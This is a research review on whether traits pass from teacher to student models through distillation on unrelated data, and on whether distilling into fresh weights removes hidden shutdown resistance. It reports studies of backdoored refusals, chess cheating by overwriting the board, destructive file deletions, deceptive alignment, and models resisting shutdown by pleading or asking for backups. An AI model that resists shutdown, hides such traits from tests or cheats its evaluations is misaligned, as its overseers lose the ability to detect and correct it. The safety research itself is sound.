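$M_{ts}$ is the transfer from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$, $a_t$ is how well the teacher transmits a preference, and $b_s$ is how readily the student acquires one. Across 13 grids of teacher and student checkpoints, which included other versions of the model and other animals, the product $a_t b_s$ explained 85–97% of the variation in transfer. Adding a term for the distance between the two checkpoints raised this to 95–98%.

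Suppose model A has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, and model B has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$. The predicted transfer is 0.72 from A to B, 0.06 from B to A, and 0.16 from A to a copy of itself. A developer who tested A only on its own base would see a weak effect and might conclude that A's outputs were harmless, although they would affect B strongly.

The researchers fitted this formula to checkpoints from single pretraining runs. The example extends it to separately trained models, for which they offer it only as a possible explanation. Another result is consistent with this explanation. They measured how strongly 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs influenced six other models that shared their starting weights. After they accounted for a teacher's own preference, knowing how much of it the teacher had passed to its own base barely improved their prediction of its influence on the other models.

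### Matching output layers

The checkpoints show that receptiveness varies, but not why one network can pick up another's signal. Brockers and colleagues give the most precise explanation, although it comes from small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

As in Kitkana and Arora's experiment, the student trains only on random noise to match the teacher's meaningless extra outputs. The network turns an image into 256 internal numbers. One output layer, the *class head*, turns these into scores for the ten digits, and another, the *auxiliary head*, turns them into the extra outputs.

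Traits still passed to a student whose hidden layers started from new random weights, as long as both heads matched the teacher's and there were enough extra outputs. They also passed when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or used a convolutional design. The student's capacity did matter, since very narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's representation and very wide ones fitted the noise without generalizing.

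A network with only two internal numbers shows why the heads matter. Suppose the teacher's internal numbers are $z_1$ and $z_2$, its auxiliary head outputs $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, and its class head reads the answer from $z_1$. The student's internal numbers are $u_1$ and $u_2$, and its class head reads from $u_1$. If the student has the same auxiliary head, it can match both outputs only when $u_1 = z_1$ and $u_2 = z_2$, so its class head gives the right answer even if its hidden layers started from unrelated weights. If its auxiliary head instead outputs $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_2 - u_1$, matching the teacher gives $u_1 = z_2$ and $u_2 = z_1$. The student has then learned everything in the teacher's auxiliary outputs, but its class head reads the wrong number.

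In these experiments, a mismatched class head hurts transfer more than a mismatched auxiliary head. The class head receives no training while the student learns from noise, so a mismatch there is never corrected. When the researchers randomized it, accuracy stayed at chance for every number of extra outputs. Randomizing the auxiliary head sharply reduced accuracy, but the student trains that head and can partly repair it if the hidden layers share the teacher's starting weights. According to the researchers' theory, randomizing both the hidden layers and the auxiliary head eliminates transfer, because the student then has neither the teacher's starting representation nor a reliable way to interpret the signal.

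A student with entirely fresh weights has random hidden layers and random heads, so on this theory it should acquire nothing. But the theory may not carry over directly from digits to language. Brockers and colleagues point out that a language model has a single output layer for its whole vocabulary, which makes related and unrelated outputs hard to separate. A fresh language student also trains this layer on everything the teacher writes about, including dogs and shutdowns, while the digit student's class head stays at its starting values. As the language student learns to predict the same tokens as the teacher, its output layer could become compatible with the teacher's, even though it started out random.

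That would also help reconcile the digit results with transfer between separately pretrained Pythia and OLMo models. Those models began with different random output layers but had all learned to predict similar human text with similar vocabularies. Pretraining may have made them compatible enough for a weak signal to pass. This explanation was not tested directly in these experiments.

### How close do these students come to fresh weights?

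The language-model students closest to fresh weights were Pythia-160M checkpoints from step 1,000 of 143,000 in pretraining, which Tang and colleagues included in soft-label experiments with bears. When teacher and student were both at step 1,000, almost nothing passed. Teachers from step 1,000 also passed almost nothing to students from later in training, so we can't tell whether a student at step 1,000 could have learned from a better teacher.

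The 2,000-step models are more informative because they could already teach. The researchers compared them with later models in 33 grids of teachers and students from different points in training. In every grid, a teacher built from the 2,000-step model passed its preference to students from later in training. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to the 2,000-step student. By 4,000 steps, students could acquire the preference.

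The student may have been too early in training to express any preference, so this result may not show that such networks are protected from their teachers' traits. A model that has barely learned which words follow which may not connect "the animal I admire most" with the small changes that distillation made to its predictions. The researchers also trained the student for only 625 steps, and only through a LoRA update.

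A company training a student from scratch would keep training it on the teacher's outputs for the whole of pretraining, so the student would pass through the stage at which Pythia became receptive while still learning from the teacher. Two thousand Pythia steps cover about 4 billion tokens, and 4,000 cover about 8 billion. The English-and-Korean students of Lee and colleagues, which started from random weights, trained on about 2 billion tokens. The point at which a network becomes receptive surely depends on more than token count, but those students may have had too little training to show subliminal transfer, even if larger ones would.

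Lee and colleagues were not looking for trait transfer, and their teachers had no planted preference to pass on. An experiment combining their method with that of Tang and colleagues would take the outputs of a teacher with a known preference, remove the visible traces of that preference, train a language model from random weights on what remains, and compare it with a control student of an unbiased teacher.

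A student that learns everything from its teacher's outputs may still pick up the teacher's traits, even if it starts from different weights. According to Brockers and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues did get transfer across architectures in the original work, but only after first distilling the student on the teacher, a step known as behavioral cloning. A student trained entirely on its teacher's outputs goes through that step by design.

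## Which behaviours pass, and which stay behind?

A liking for dogs is about the simplest trait a model can have. To resist shutdown, a model needs the skill to argue or to copy its files, and a readiness to use that skill in the middle of a task. If the resistance is hidden, something must also determine when it shows. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a rubric for replies to a shutdown announcement that counts pleading, playing on the user's guilt and asking for a backup as resistance, but not offering to finish tasks or write handover notes.

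Other researchers have tested the components separately, using proxies that they could introduce into a teacher and measure in a student. In nearly all of these experiments, the student starts from the teacher's base model, which is the most favourable condition for transfer.

### A skill the student never had

Dubiński and colleagues used stand-ins because the kinds of misalignment that worry them, such as scheming and secret loyalties, are hard to elicit and measure reliably. For their first experiment, they wanted a skill that no model could have seen in pretraining, so they built a tiny network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 examples of what the network does.

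This teacher continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. The researchers threw out anything that contained digits or words from the original task. A student from the same base model then learned to match the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens at each position. The researchers masked digits and number words in these probabilities too.

The score is R², the share of the variation in the tiny network's outputs that a set of predictions accounts for. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

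| Predictions from | R² |
|---|---|
| The average answer | 0.00 |
| A linear formula fitted to the task's own examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's sampled text | 0.00 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Teacher | 0.92 |

The student trained on probabilities beat the linear formula, so it had learned some of what makes the network nonlinear, from text that wasn't about numbers or networks. But this was the best of three attempts. With two other random networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, below the linear formulas' 0.27 and 0.26. All three students had certainly learned something, but only the first clearly learned more than a rough linear version of the task.

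The student trained on sampled text picked up almost none of the skill, but it did learn the answer format. It replied with four whole numbers every time, whereas the untrained model did so on 3 of 3,000 questions.

Letter counting, which did not pass from Qwen to Nemotron, transferred better within the Qwen family. Training on the teacher's sampled answers, without its probabilities, raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the untrained model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

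Resisting shutdown is more like letter counting than like the random network, because a capable base model already has the skills to resist and would only have to become more inclined to use them.

In the same experiments, Dubiński and colleagues tested the theory that subliminal learning amounts to copying a steering vector. They trained a vector directly on each task's labelled examples and added it at one layer of the untrained model. On the random network, the vector did as well as the student (0.39 against 0.38). But when they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%, but it got nothing right when the true count was between 11 and 15, beyond the range the teacher had trained on. The student with attention-only LoRA got 11.1% of those right, which is less than the 20% expected from guessing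 among the five numbers but more than the untrained model's 0.1%. Adding a vector at one layer evidently doesn't reproduce everything that passed from teacher to student.

### Cheating at chess and deleting files

To test a disposition, Dubiński and colleagues used a chess benchmark in which a model plays an engine too strong for it and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board state. They searched for a steering vector that makes Qwen3.6-27B cheat. With this vector, the teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of its games.

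The teacher then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and three students learned from its probabilities on them. The students cheated or tried to in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games, an average of 58.3%, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. They won 43.2% of games. Students of an unsteered teacher, and of teachers steered with random vectors of the same strength, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers did not by itself make the model cheat more. Each rate comes from only 64 games, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

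It matters more how the researchers made the teacher. The vector acts on the model in every task, so it shifts the probabilities of digits as well as chess moves. If the teacher had learned to cheat through training, and only at games, the cheating might have affected its numbers less.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a bias that comes from training. They made a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns such as "remov" and "purg". They trained a student on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file,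 in which it could take either a destructive action or a reversible one.

The student chose the destructive action first on 35.5% of trials, 34.3 points more than the untrained model. Part of that increase is unrelated to deletion. The rate also rose to 16.4% in a student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and to 6.9% in a student whose teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. The fine-tuned teachers all wrote short plans that immediately committed to one action. A student that copies this habit acts without checking, and its first action is sometimes destructive.

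To separate the two effects, Dang and colleagues ran the students' tool calls, showed them the results, and let them look things up without penalty. The controls fell back to within two points of the untrained model. The biased student still acted destructively first in 24.9% of episodes, 20.0 points more than the student of the reversible teacher. Of its episodes, 33.9% ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

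In the single-step test, the three students scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, and the filter had kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans for each, respectively. The student with the fewest surviving plans was the most destructive. One possible explanation is that strongly biased teachers produce more plans for the filter to delete and also pass on more of their bias. Another is that the filter deletes all of a biased teacher's plans for certain tasks, so the student trains on a skewed set of tasks, which inspecting single plans wouldn't reveal. Heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

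The researchers had a second model check the 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one, and transfer did not fall.

When the prompt forbade destruction, all but one of the students complied in at least 97% of trials, and the exception complied in about 86%. Distillation changed what the students do without instructions, which falls short of making them resist an instruction. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* is closer to the hidden case, because its teachers conceal behaviours such as hard-coding the answers to test cases.

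### Misalignment under three ways of training

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* compares three ways of training students from the same misaligned teachers: on-policy distillation, training on text sampled from the teacher, and training on the teacher's probabilities for that text (*off-policy* distillation). The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary assistant on harmful replies to one kind of request, such as medical advice. They then trained students from the same base on unrelated prompts.

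The transfer data consisted of either maths problems or everyday requests for advice, tutoring, critique and summaries on 29 subjects. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, a judge model removed replies to the everyday requests that looked misaligned. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge rated coherent but misaligned for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four teachers. The untrained model scores 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%.

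| Training method | Everyday requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Off-policy distillation passes on more than sampled text does, as one would expect of soft labels. The on-policy result is less obvious, because the student never sees the teacher's text and still ends up nearly as misaligned as under off-policy distillation. The researchers suspected that the teacher might be rewarding the occasional bad reply the student produced by chance. But when they deleted those replies before each update, which left 80–85% of the text, the student became just as misaligned.

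The gap between the everyday-request and maths columns is larger than any gap between the methods, even though the maths set had over six times as many examples. Some of what passes through everyday requests may be visible in the replies. A reply about investing can lean slightly towards recklessness and still get past a judge, while the solution to an equation leaves little room for that. Maths problems did pass on something, though. Students reached 21.8% even in a test where the text was the dataset's own worked solutions and the teacher supplied only the probabilities.

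In distillation, one model can write the text while another scores it, so the researchers also tried scoring each teacher's text with the other teacher. One Qwen3-14B teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and another to write harmful sports summaries. Students that learned from the medical teacher's probabilities were misaligned in 52.8% of replies when that teacher also wrote the text, and in 51.7% when the sports teacher wrote it. For students of the sports teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical teacher's. Misalignment also carried over more within a type of request than within a subject. For example, a student of a teacher that gave harmful medical advice was more likely to give harmful sports advice than harmful medical summaries.

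In the last experiment, the researchers instead distilled an aligned teacher into already misaligned students, using the everyday requests. All three methods reduced misalignment almost to the untrained model's level. Training on an aligned teacher's probabilities could do this even when the text was the same kind of harmful material that had misaligned the students.

Alignment returned almost completely, whereas misalignment passed only in part. The researchers suggest this is because the models had been through extensive safety training before a brief fine-tuning run misaligned them. If so, distillation was restoring older, better-established behaviour. A company with a deferential model might face the reverse, because its model argued about shutdowns first and learned to comply later, from several thousand conversations.

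We also can't tell from the results whether the realigned students lost their misalignment or only stopped showing it. They started from the misaligned weights, much as Lee and colleagues' pretrained student started from weights that already encoded Korean. A relearning attack on the realigned students would settle the question.

### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because a backdoored model otherwise behaves normally, a backdoor is the closest thing in these experiments to resistance that ordinary tests miss.

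In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors with a trait that is active all the time. They fine-tuned some teachers on benchmark questions to raise their scores, and trained others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then trained Qwen and Gemma students, the same size as their teachers or smaller, on 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 answers to ordinary questions. The students learned from either sampled text or the teachers' probabilities.

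Benchmark knowledge passed in all four conditions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the students gained an average of 3.2 points from sampled number sequences and 4.8 points from sampled answers. Training on probabilities did no better than training on sampled text. The GPQA gains are less solid than they look, because in a control with the smallest student, numbers from an ordinary teacher raised the score by 2.0 points and numbers from the benchmark teacher by 3.5, a difference of three questions on a 198-question test. The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is better. The same student scored 56.3% after training on the benchmark teacher's numbers and 47.4% after training on the ordinary teacher's, a difference of about 100 questions. Most of these results come from a single training run.

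Backdoors behaved differently. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests, but students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% on average, slightly less than the untrained models' 2.2%. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.5%, and the highest rate for any student was 85.5%. That student saw no examples of the backdoor and refused in its own words. No student reproduced the teacher's fixed refusal sentence, so a search for it would have found nothing.

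Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how widely each trait affects the teacher. Learning a benchmark shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly in many places, including on text unrelated to science, so any large sample of its text reflects the shift. A backdoor changes the teacher's behaviour at the trigger and almost nothing else, so if the trigger never occurs in the transfer data, the text contains next to nothing for the student to learn. Consistent with this, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit the behaviour, with changes of −0.6, +0.2 and −1.0 points. But that teacher had learned the behaviour poorly, acting destructively in 18%, 35% and 64% of triggered trials across three runs, and the researchers say this may be why nothing passed.

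The French experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise. These teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name and 0.0% of the others. Each teacher then wrote number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, and a student learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 of them. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name or no name. They also answered in French for women's names that the teachers had not trained on (20.2%) and for a new phrasing of the prompt (17.3%).

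The student had learned both the behaviour and its condition from the numbers, so the teacher's probabilities must have changed on number prompts, even though the trigger never appeared there. This is unsurprising because the same weights produce French replies and lists of digits. Training on French replies slightly changes the digit probabilities unless something keeps them fixed, and the teacher's English examples constrained only the language of its replies.

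A better account of the pattern is probably that conditional traits leave a much fainter signal outside their trigger, so that a student needs more information to pick it up. The cost of a faint signal is easy to work out for sampled text. Suppose that the untrained model writes a certain digit 10% of the time at some position. A broad trait raises this to 11%, and a conditional trait raises it to 10.1%. In a sample of $n$ digits, the observed share typically misses the true one by

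$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The sample needs about 3,600 digits for the broad trait and 360,000 for the conditional one to bring this error down to half the size of the shift. The conditional trait needs a hundred times as much text because its signal is a tenth as strong. If the student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled digits, it gets the 10.1% directly.

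Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training a student on far more sampled text, 4.5 million number sequences. The student acquired the French backdoor, but it first answered in French only after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0% and then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The teacher in this run had a steering vector instead of fine-tuned weights, so the comparison with the run with 90,000 sequences is rough.

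The backdoor experiments are mostly consistent with the idea that the amount of information determines the outcome. The rates for Mansurov and colleagues are averages over four students and four triggers.

| Study | Behaviour after the trigger | Transfer data | Student learns from | Student's rate after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Refusing | 3,000 number sequences | Sampled text | 2.1% (untrained: 2.2%) |
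| | | 3,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 9.9% |
| | | 3,000 ordinary answers | Sampled text | 1.3% |
| | | 3,000 ordinary answers | Probabilities | 31.0% |
| Dang and colleagues | Destructive action | At most 400 short plans | Sampled text | No change |
| Dubiński and colleagues | French | 90,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 23.5% (untrained: 0%) |
| | | 4.5 million number sequences | Sampled text | 8.5% |

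The two failures with sampled text both used a few thousand examples or fewer. At that size the French backdoor would have failed too.

The three French students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, but the researchers had kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which a developer would have no reason to do. Transfer also depended heavily on how LoRA was applied. When the update covered all the layers at the same rank, the rate never exceeded 1%, and the researchers suspect that backdoors pass less easily as the number of trainable weights grows. That would make a student relatively safe if all its weights were trained, but Mansurov and colleagues did train all their students' weights, and those students acquired refusals from probabilities rather well. Ordinary answers may have helped, since the teacher's probabilities for the first word of any reply could contain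 a trace of the refusal, much as they contained traces of "bear" in the soft-label experiments on animals.

A zero in the table also doesn't prove that nothing passed. Dubiński and colleagues measured how much more strongly each model leaned towards French after a woman's name than after a man's, on a logarithmic scale, whether or not it then answered in French. The lean was 42 for the teachers and 12 for the students. A student produces French only when the lean outweighs its strong habit of replying in English. In some of the researchers' other runs, the lean was present but no French appeared, so counting replies would have shown no transfer. Mansurov and colleagues looked for a similar lean towards the refusal sentence and found a weak one.

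It is hard to say whether hidden resistance is broad or conditional in this sense. A model that resists only when it receives one odd string of characters has a conditional trait. But if a model is generally reluctant to be interrupted, and later training has taught it not to say so, the reluctance may still affect its probabilities in many kinds of ordinary conversation, which would make it closer to the benchmark knowledge.

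### Related traits, and tests that miss them

Even when a trait passes, the student may show it in a different form. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and then measured how much a student's preference for each of the 30 had grown. For teacher preference $z$ and student answer $z'$, the gain is

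$$SL(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

where the average is over ten questions $q$, such as "What's your favorite color?" If a student's probability of answering "green" doubles on every question, the gain for green is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The experiments covered five models and several kinds of transfer data, including numbers, chemical symbols and Python code. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's preference for some other answer rose more than its preference for the teacher's. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 508 of the 678 cases, the other answer came from the same colour family, region or animal group as the teacher's.

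The teacher's trait came first about one time in four. With 29 rivals, it would come first only one time in 30 by luck, so the 678 does not mean that transfer failed. The student does learn about the teacher's preference, but often picks up a similar one instead, as when the wolf-lovers' students named the wolverine.

If dispositions behave like colours, a student of a model that resists shutdown might instead be slow to hand over a task or argue more about corrections. A test for the teacher's exact behaviour would miss this, and a general safety test might too.

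Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, give a clear example of a general test failing to detect a disposition, this time with students built on different base models from their teachers. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one towards accepting a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal, the other towards avoiding it. Both versions then answered the same science and technical questions, and Tang and Yen trained the students only on the correct answers. They tested the students on ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and has it choose between its objective and a stated risk of harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm 58.7% of the time when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 31.0% of the time when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%.

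Two standard benchmarks of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, and they hadn't distinguished between the teachers either. A developer who screened the harm-accepting teacher with those benchmarks would have found it about as safe as the original Qwen.

Mistral-Small teachers trained in the same way passed on less of the disposition to their students, and hardly any to Granite. The training method mattered less. With on-policy distillation, the harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B teacher still produced students that avoided harm more often, by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite.

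Tang and Yen then tried to train the disposition out with preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of replies and trains it towards the better one. They gave the same training, on general safety examples, to students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original Qwen3-32B. All the students became more careful, but those of the harm-accepting teacher were still less careful than the others. For Qwen2.5-7B the gap shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8. For Granite it shrank from 16.6 to 7.0, but both Granite students also became less willing to act when the only risk was to property.

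## What do the two results imply for a model trained to defer?

In his essay on the unlearning work, Bruce Lee goes beyond what the experiments showed. He considers a model suspected of being deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves safely in training and testing while keeping aims that its developers would not accept. Lee expects that distilling this model into fresh weights would improve the odds of getting a model that really is safe, because the student would learn the safe behavior without the motive behind it. If he is right, the company with the deferential model can similarly train a new network on the old one's polite shutdowns and leave behind whatever used to make the old one argue.

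### The argument at its strongest

A fresh student has none of the teacher's weights, so it can learn about shutdown from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs, which show only compliance on the transfer data. Neural networks mostly interpolate, handling a new input by combining what they learned from similar examples, so the student should comply in situations like those it trained on. To resist, it would have to extrapolate beyond them without the structure that the teacher built up in its early training. Lee also relies on the early finding that a teacher's traits pass through unrelated data only when teacher and student share an initialization.

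The argument has another strength that Lee does not mention. The better a teacher hides its resistance, the less of it appears in the transfer data, and a teacher that never slips gives its student only examples of compliance. The deceptive model that developers have most reason to fear would therefore also make the best teacher.

Lee presents all this as speculation, and its steps are not equally secure.

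### Which steps hold up

The claim that a fresh student learns about the teacher only from its outputs is true by construction. If $A$ stands for the whole training procedure, the student's final weights are

$$\theta_S = A\big(D,\; p_T|_D,\; s\big)$$

where $D$ is the transfer data, $p_T|_D$ is the teacher's probabilities on that data, and $s$ is the random seed that sets the starting weights. The teacher's own weights do not appear. Two teachers with identical probabilities on $D$ produce the same student from the same seed, however differently they would behave elsewhere. A same-base student has no such guarantee, because its starting weights come from the teacher's own pretraining and may already contain the cause of the arguing.

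The claim that the outputs show only compliance is less secure. It may be true of the text, which the company can search, but it is probably false of the probabilities. A teacher that complies every time can still give "No" a probability of 0.01, and nobody can inspect billions of such numbers by eye.

The claim about interpolation is weaker still. *Emergent misalignment* is a surprising effect of narrow fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes how a model fine-tuned only on insecure code can endorse AI dominance and extremist politics, although neither appeared in its fine-tuning examples. Those models had probably learned what a malicious character sounds like from human writing during pretraining, but a fresh student trained on a large sample of the internet would learn the same thing.

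The remaining step in Lee's argument, that traits need a shared initialization, has weakened most since he wrote. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between models that differed in every property they varied, though mostly weakly. Blank and colleagues found the opposite when they trained OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers and Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers. The table shows how often each student named the teacher's favourite animal, with the untrained model's rate in brackets.

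| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | 1.2% (2.0%) | 5.2% (10.1%) | 2.6% (8.4%) |
| Qwen to OLMo | 1.7% (1.5%) | 13.2% (11.9%) | 6.2% (11.3%) |

They conclude that the preferences did not transfer, but the comparison with an untrained model makes small effects hard to see. Four of the six rates fell well below the untrained model's, which suggests that training on numbers alone makes these students name the animals less often. A control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers would have been a fairer baseline. Tang and colleagues used such controls and still found a typical gain of only a few points between different models. The two results are therefore compatible. Different starting weights make transfer much weaker without ruling it out, and neither group tested a student that began distillation from random weights.

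### What the outputs carry

Both lines of research make sense if the main factor is how much the hidden trait changes the teacher's outputs on the transfer data. This is an inference that none of the experiments set out to test.

The teacher that had unlearned Korean still had most of the machinery for the language, but that machinery hardly affected the outputs the student learned from. Those outputs were much like the outputs of a teacher that had never learned Korean. In the teachers that preferred bears, the preference altered the outputs in many places, and the students learned from these changes. Tang and colleagues found that most of the changes in these teachers' ten most likely tokens were unrelated to animals.

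Two other results fit this account. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the distilled student was least robust when its teacher still gave away some of the answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that transfer mostly disappears when training skips the divergence tokens.

The size of the change can be written as a sum. Let $T$ be the teacher with the hidden resistance and $T'$ an otherwise identical teacher without it. Nobody can build $T'$, but it helps to define

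$$I = \sum_{x \in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{T'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ runs over every position in the transfer data. With hard labels, $I$ measures how much evidence the sampled text contains about which of the two teachers wrote it. Suppose that at some positions the resistance raises the probability of a certain token from 10% to 10.1%. Each of those positions contributes about 0.0000055 nats.

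The students in Lee and colleagues' language experiment trained on about 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean. If one position in a million were affected, $I$ would be 0.011, and a perfect reader of the whole dataset could identify the right teacher at most 54% of the time. If one in a thousand were affected, $I$ would be 11, and the reader would be right about 99% of the time. Because a fresh student needs so much data, it may receive evidence of a trait that would be undetectable in the roughly 10,000 examples of a typical subliminal-learning experiment. Soft labels make the signal even clearer by removing sampling noise.

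A student may not acquire a trait even when the teacher's outputs carry evidence of it. Pythia models only 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost nothing from teachers whose outputs clearly affected more mature students. So a trait must change the teacher's outputs for a fresh student to inherit it, but that change isn't sufficient.

The teacher's behaviour on tests is also an unreliable guide to $I$. Tang and colleagues rewrote the synthetic documents that had taught their teachers to prefer bears. When the statement about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but they passed on much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but weakened its transfer. Two teachers with the same questionnaire score can evidently differ in what they pass on. The same could be true of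 two models that stop equally reliably when asked but were trained on conversations written in different ways.

### Four kinds of hidden resistance

Whether a fresh student inherits the resistance then depends on how the resistance affects the teacher's outputs.

#### Resistance that never reaches the outputs

The machinery behind the arguing might survive in the company's model without affecting anything the model writes, like the weight $b$ in the two-weight network when $a$ is 0. It would matter only if later retraining reconnected it. This is the closest parallel to the suppressed Korean, and Lee's argument applies well here. The machinery has no effect on the outputs used to train the fresh student, so training gives the student no push to build it, while a same-base student might start with it.

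But resistance that has no effect on the transfer data is probably rare, since even Dubiński and colleagues' French backdoor changed the teacher's probabilities for digits.

#### Resistance under rare conditions

Dubiński and colleagues describe two kinds of misalignment that appear only when the model has an opportunity. A *reward seeker* behaves well in most settings but cheats on tests with a clear score that it can exploit. A model with a *secret loyalty* behaves well unless it finds a subtle way to advance the interests of some person or government. The company's model might similarly accept every shutdown except one it judged to be permanent and unobserved.

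If that condition occurs in the transfer data, the teacher may act on it, and the student may learn from the example as it would from any other. The company might easily include such cases by accident, since long records of real work contain many kinds of situations. If the condition never occurs, the only remaining signal is the faint effect on other outputs. The French backdoor passed this way only in part, and to students with the same base as their teacher. A fresh student would probably be less receptive, but it would also see much more data. The resistance is more likely to stay behind than to pass, but I wouldn't rely on that when the teacher supplies its full probabilities.

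#### Resistance that colours everything

A model that is generally reluctant to be interrupted, and has learned not to admit it, could suggest one more step before handing over, or describe unfinished tasks as slightly more urgent than they are. No single reply would look wrong, but the reluctance would affect a large share of the outputs, and distillation would probably pass some of it on. Fresh weights offer little protection because the trait is in the training signal. The misaligned teachers in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* passed on some misalignment to students with the same base model, even through maths problems.

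The company could try to choose transfer data that, like the maths problems, leaves little room for the trait to show. The same researchers had a judge model rate how much opportunity each prompt gave for a coherent but harmful reply. A request to summarize a passage of mathematics gives very little, far less than a question about a risky investment. After narrow fine-tuning on harmful replies, models misbehaved more on the prompts with higher ratings.

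A student can't learn to stop politely from maths problems, because nobody asks the teacher to stop in them. It has to see conversations about interruptions, corrections and unfinished work, but these also give a reluctant teacher the most opportunity to show its reluctance.

#### Resistance that the student acquires for itself

Even with a perfectly deferential teacher, a student could become resistant on its own. Unlearn-and-Distill uses ordinary pretraining text as its transfer data, which at the scale of a commercial model would include stories in which machines refuse to be switched off. The student would learn to predict what those machines say. Being able to write such a character is different from behaving like one, but the company's original model learned from similar stories and did go on to argue.

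Training after distillation is probably the greater risk. Unlearn-and-Distill suggests that developers usually distil a model before post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. Post-training is less expensive on a small model, and doing it second lets developers change it without repeating the distillation. In that order, the student's deference comes from its own post-training, and the company's old model contributes little beyond general ability. If post-training rewards the student for finishing tasks, the student may learn to treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

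A student's pretraining can also affect how far later changes spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used a small model trained from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two acceptable answers. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer "misaligned", trained the model to give the other, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer in one narrow setting. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other settings, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. These answers have no moral content, so the experiment is only an analogy, but it suggests that alignment training doesn't entirely erase the influence of what a model learned earlier.

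### Does the deference itself pass?

Like an unwanted trait, deference can pass to the student only where it affects the teacher's outputs on the transfer data. Lee and colleagues distilled on pretraining text, which worked because their unwanted capability appeared on half of the pages. Requests to stop working are rare on the web, so a company that used only web text would probably pass on very little deference. To pass on more, it would have to add conversations in which the teacher defers, and the student would learn deference mainly from those.

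Lee's point about interpolation applies here. If a student stays close to its training data, it will defer in familiar situations, but its behaviour elsewhere will depend on whatever else it learned. The teacher had the same problem when it trained on several thousand shutdown conversations.

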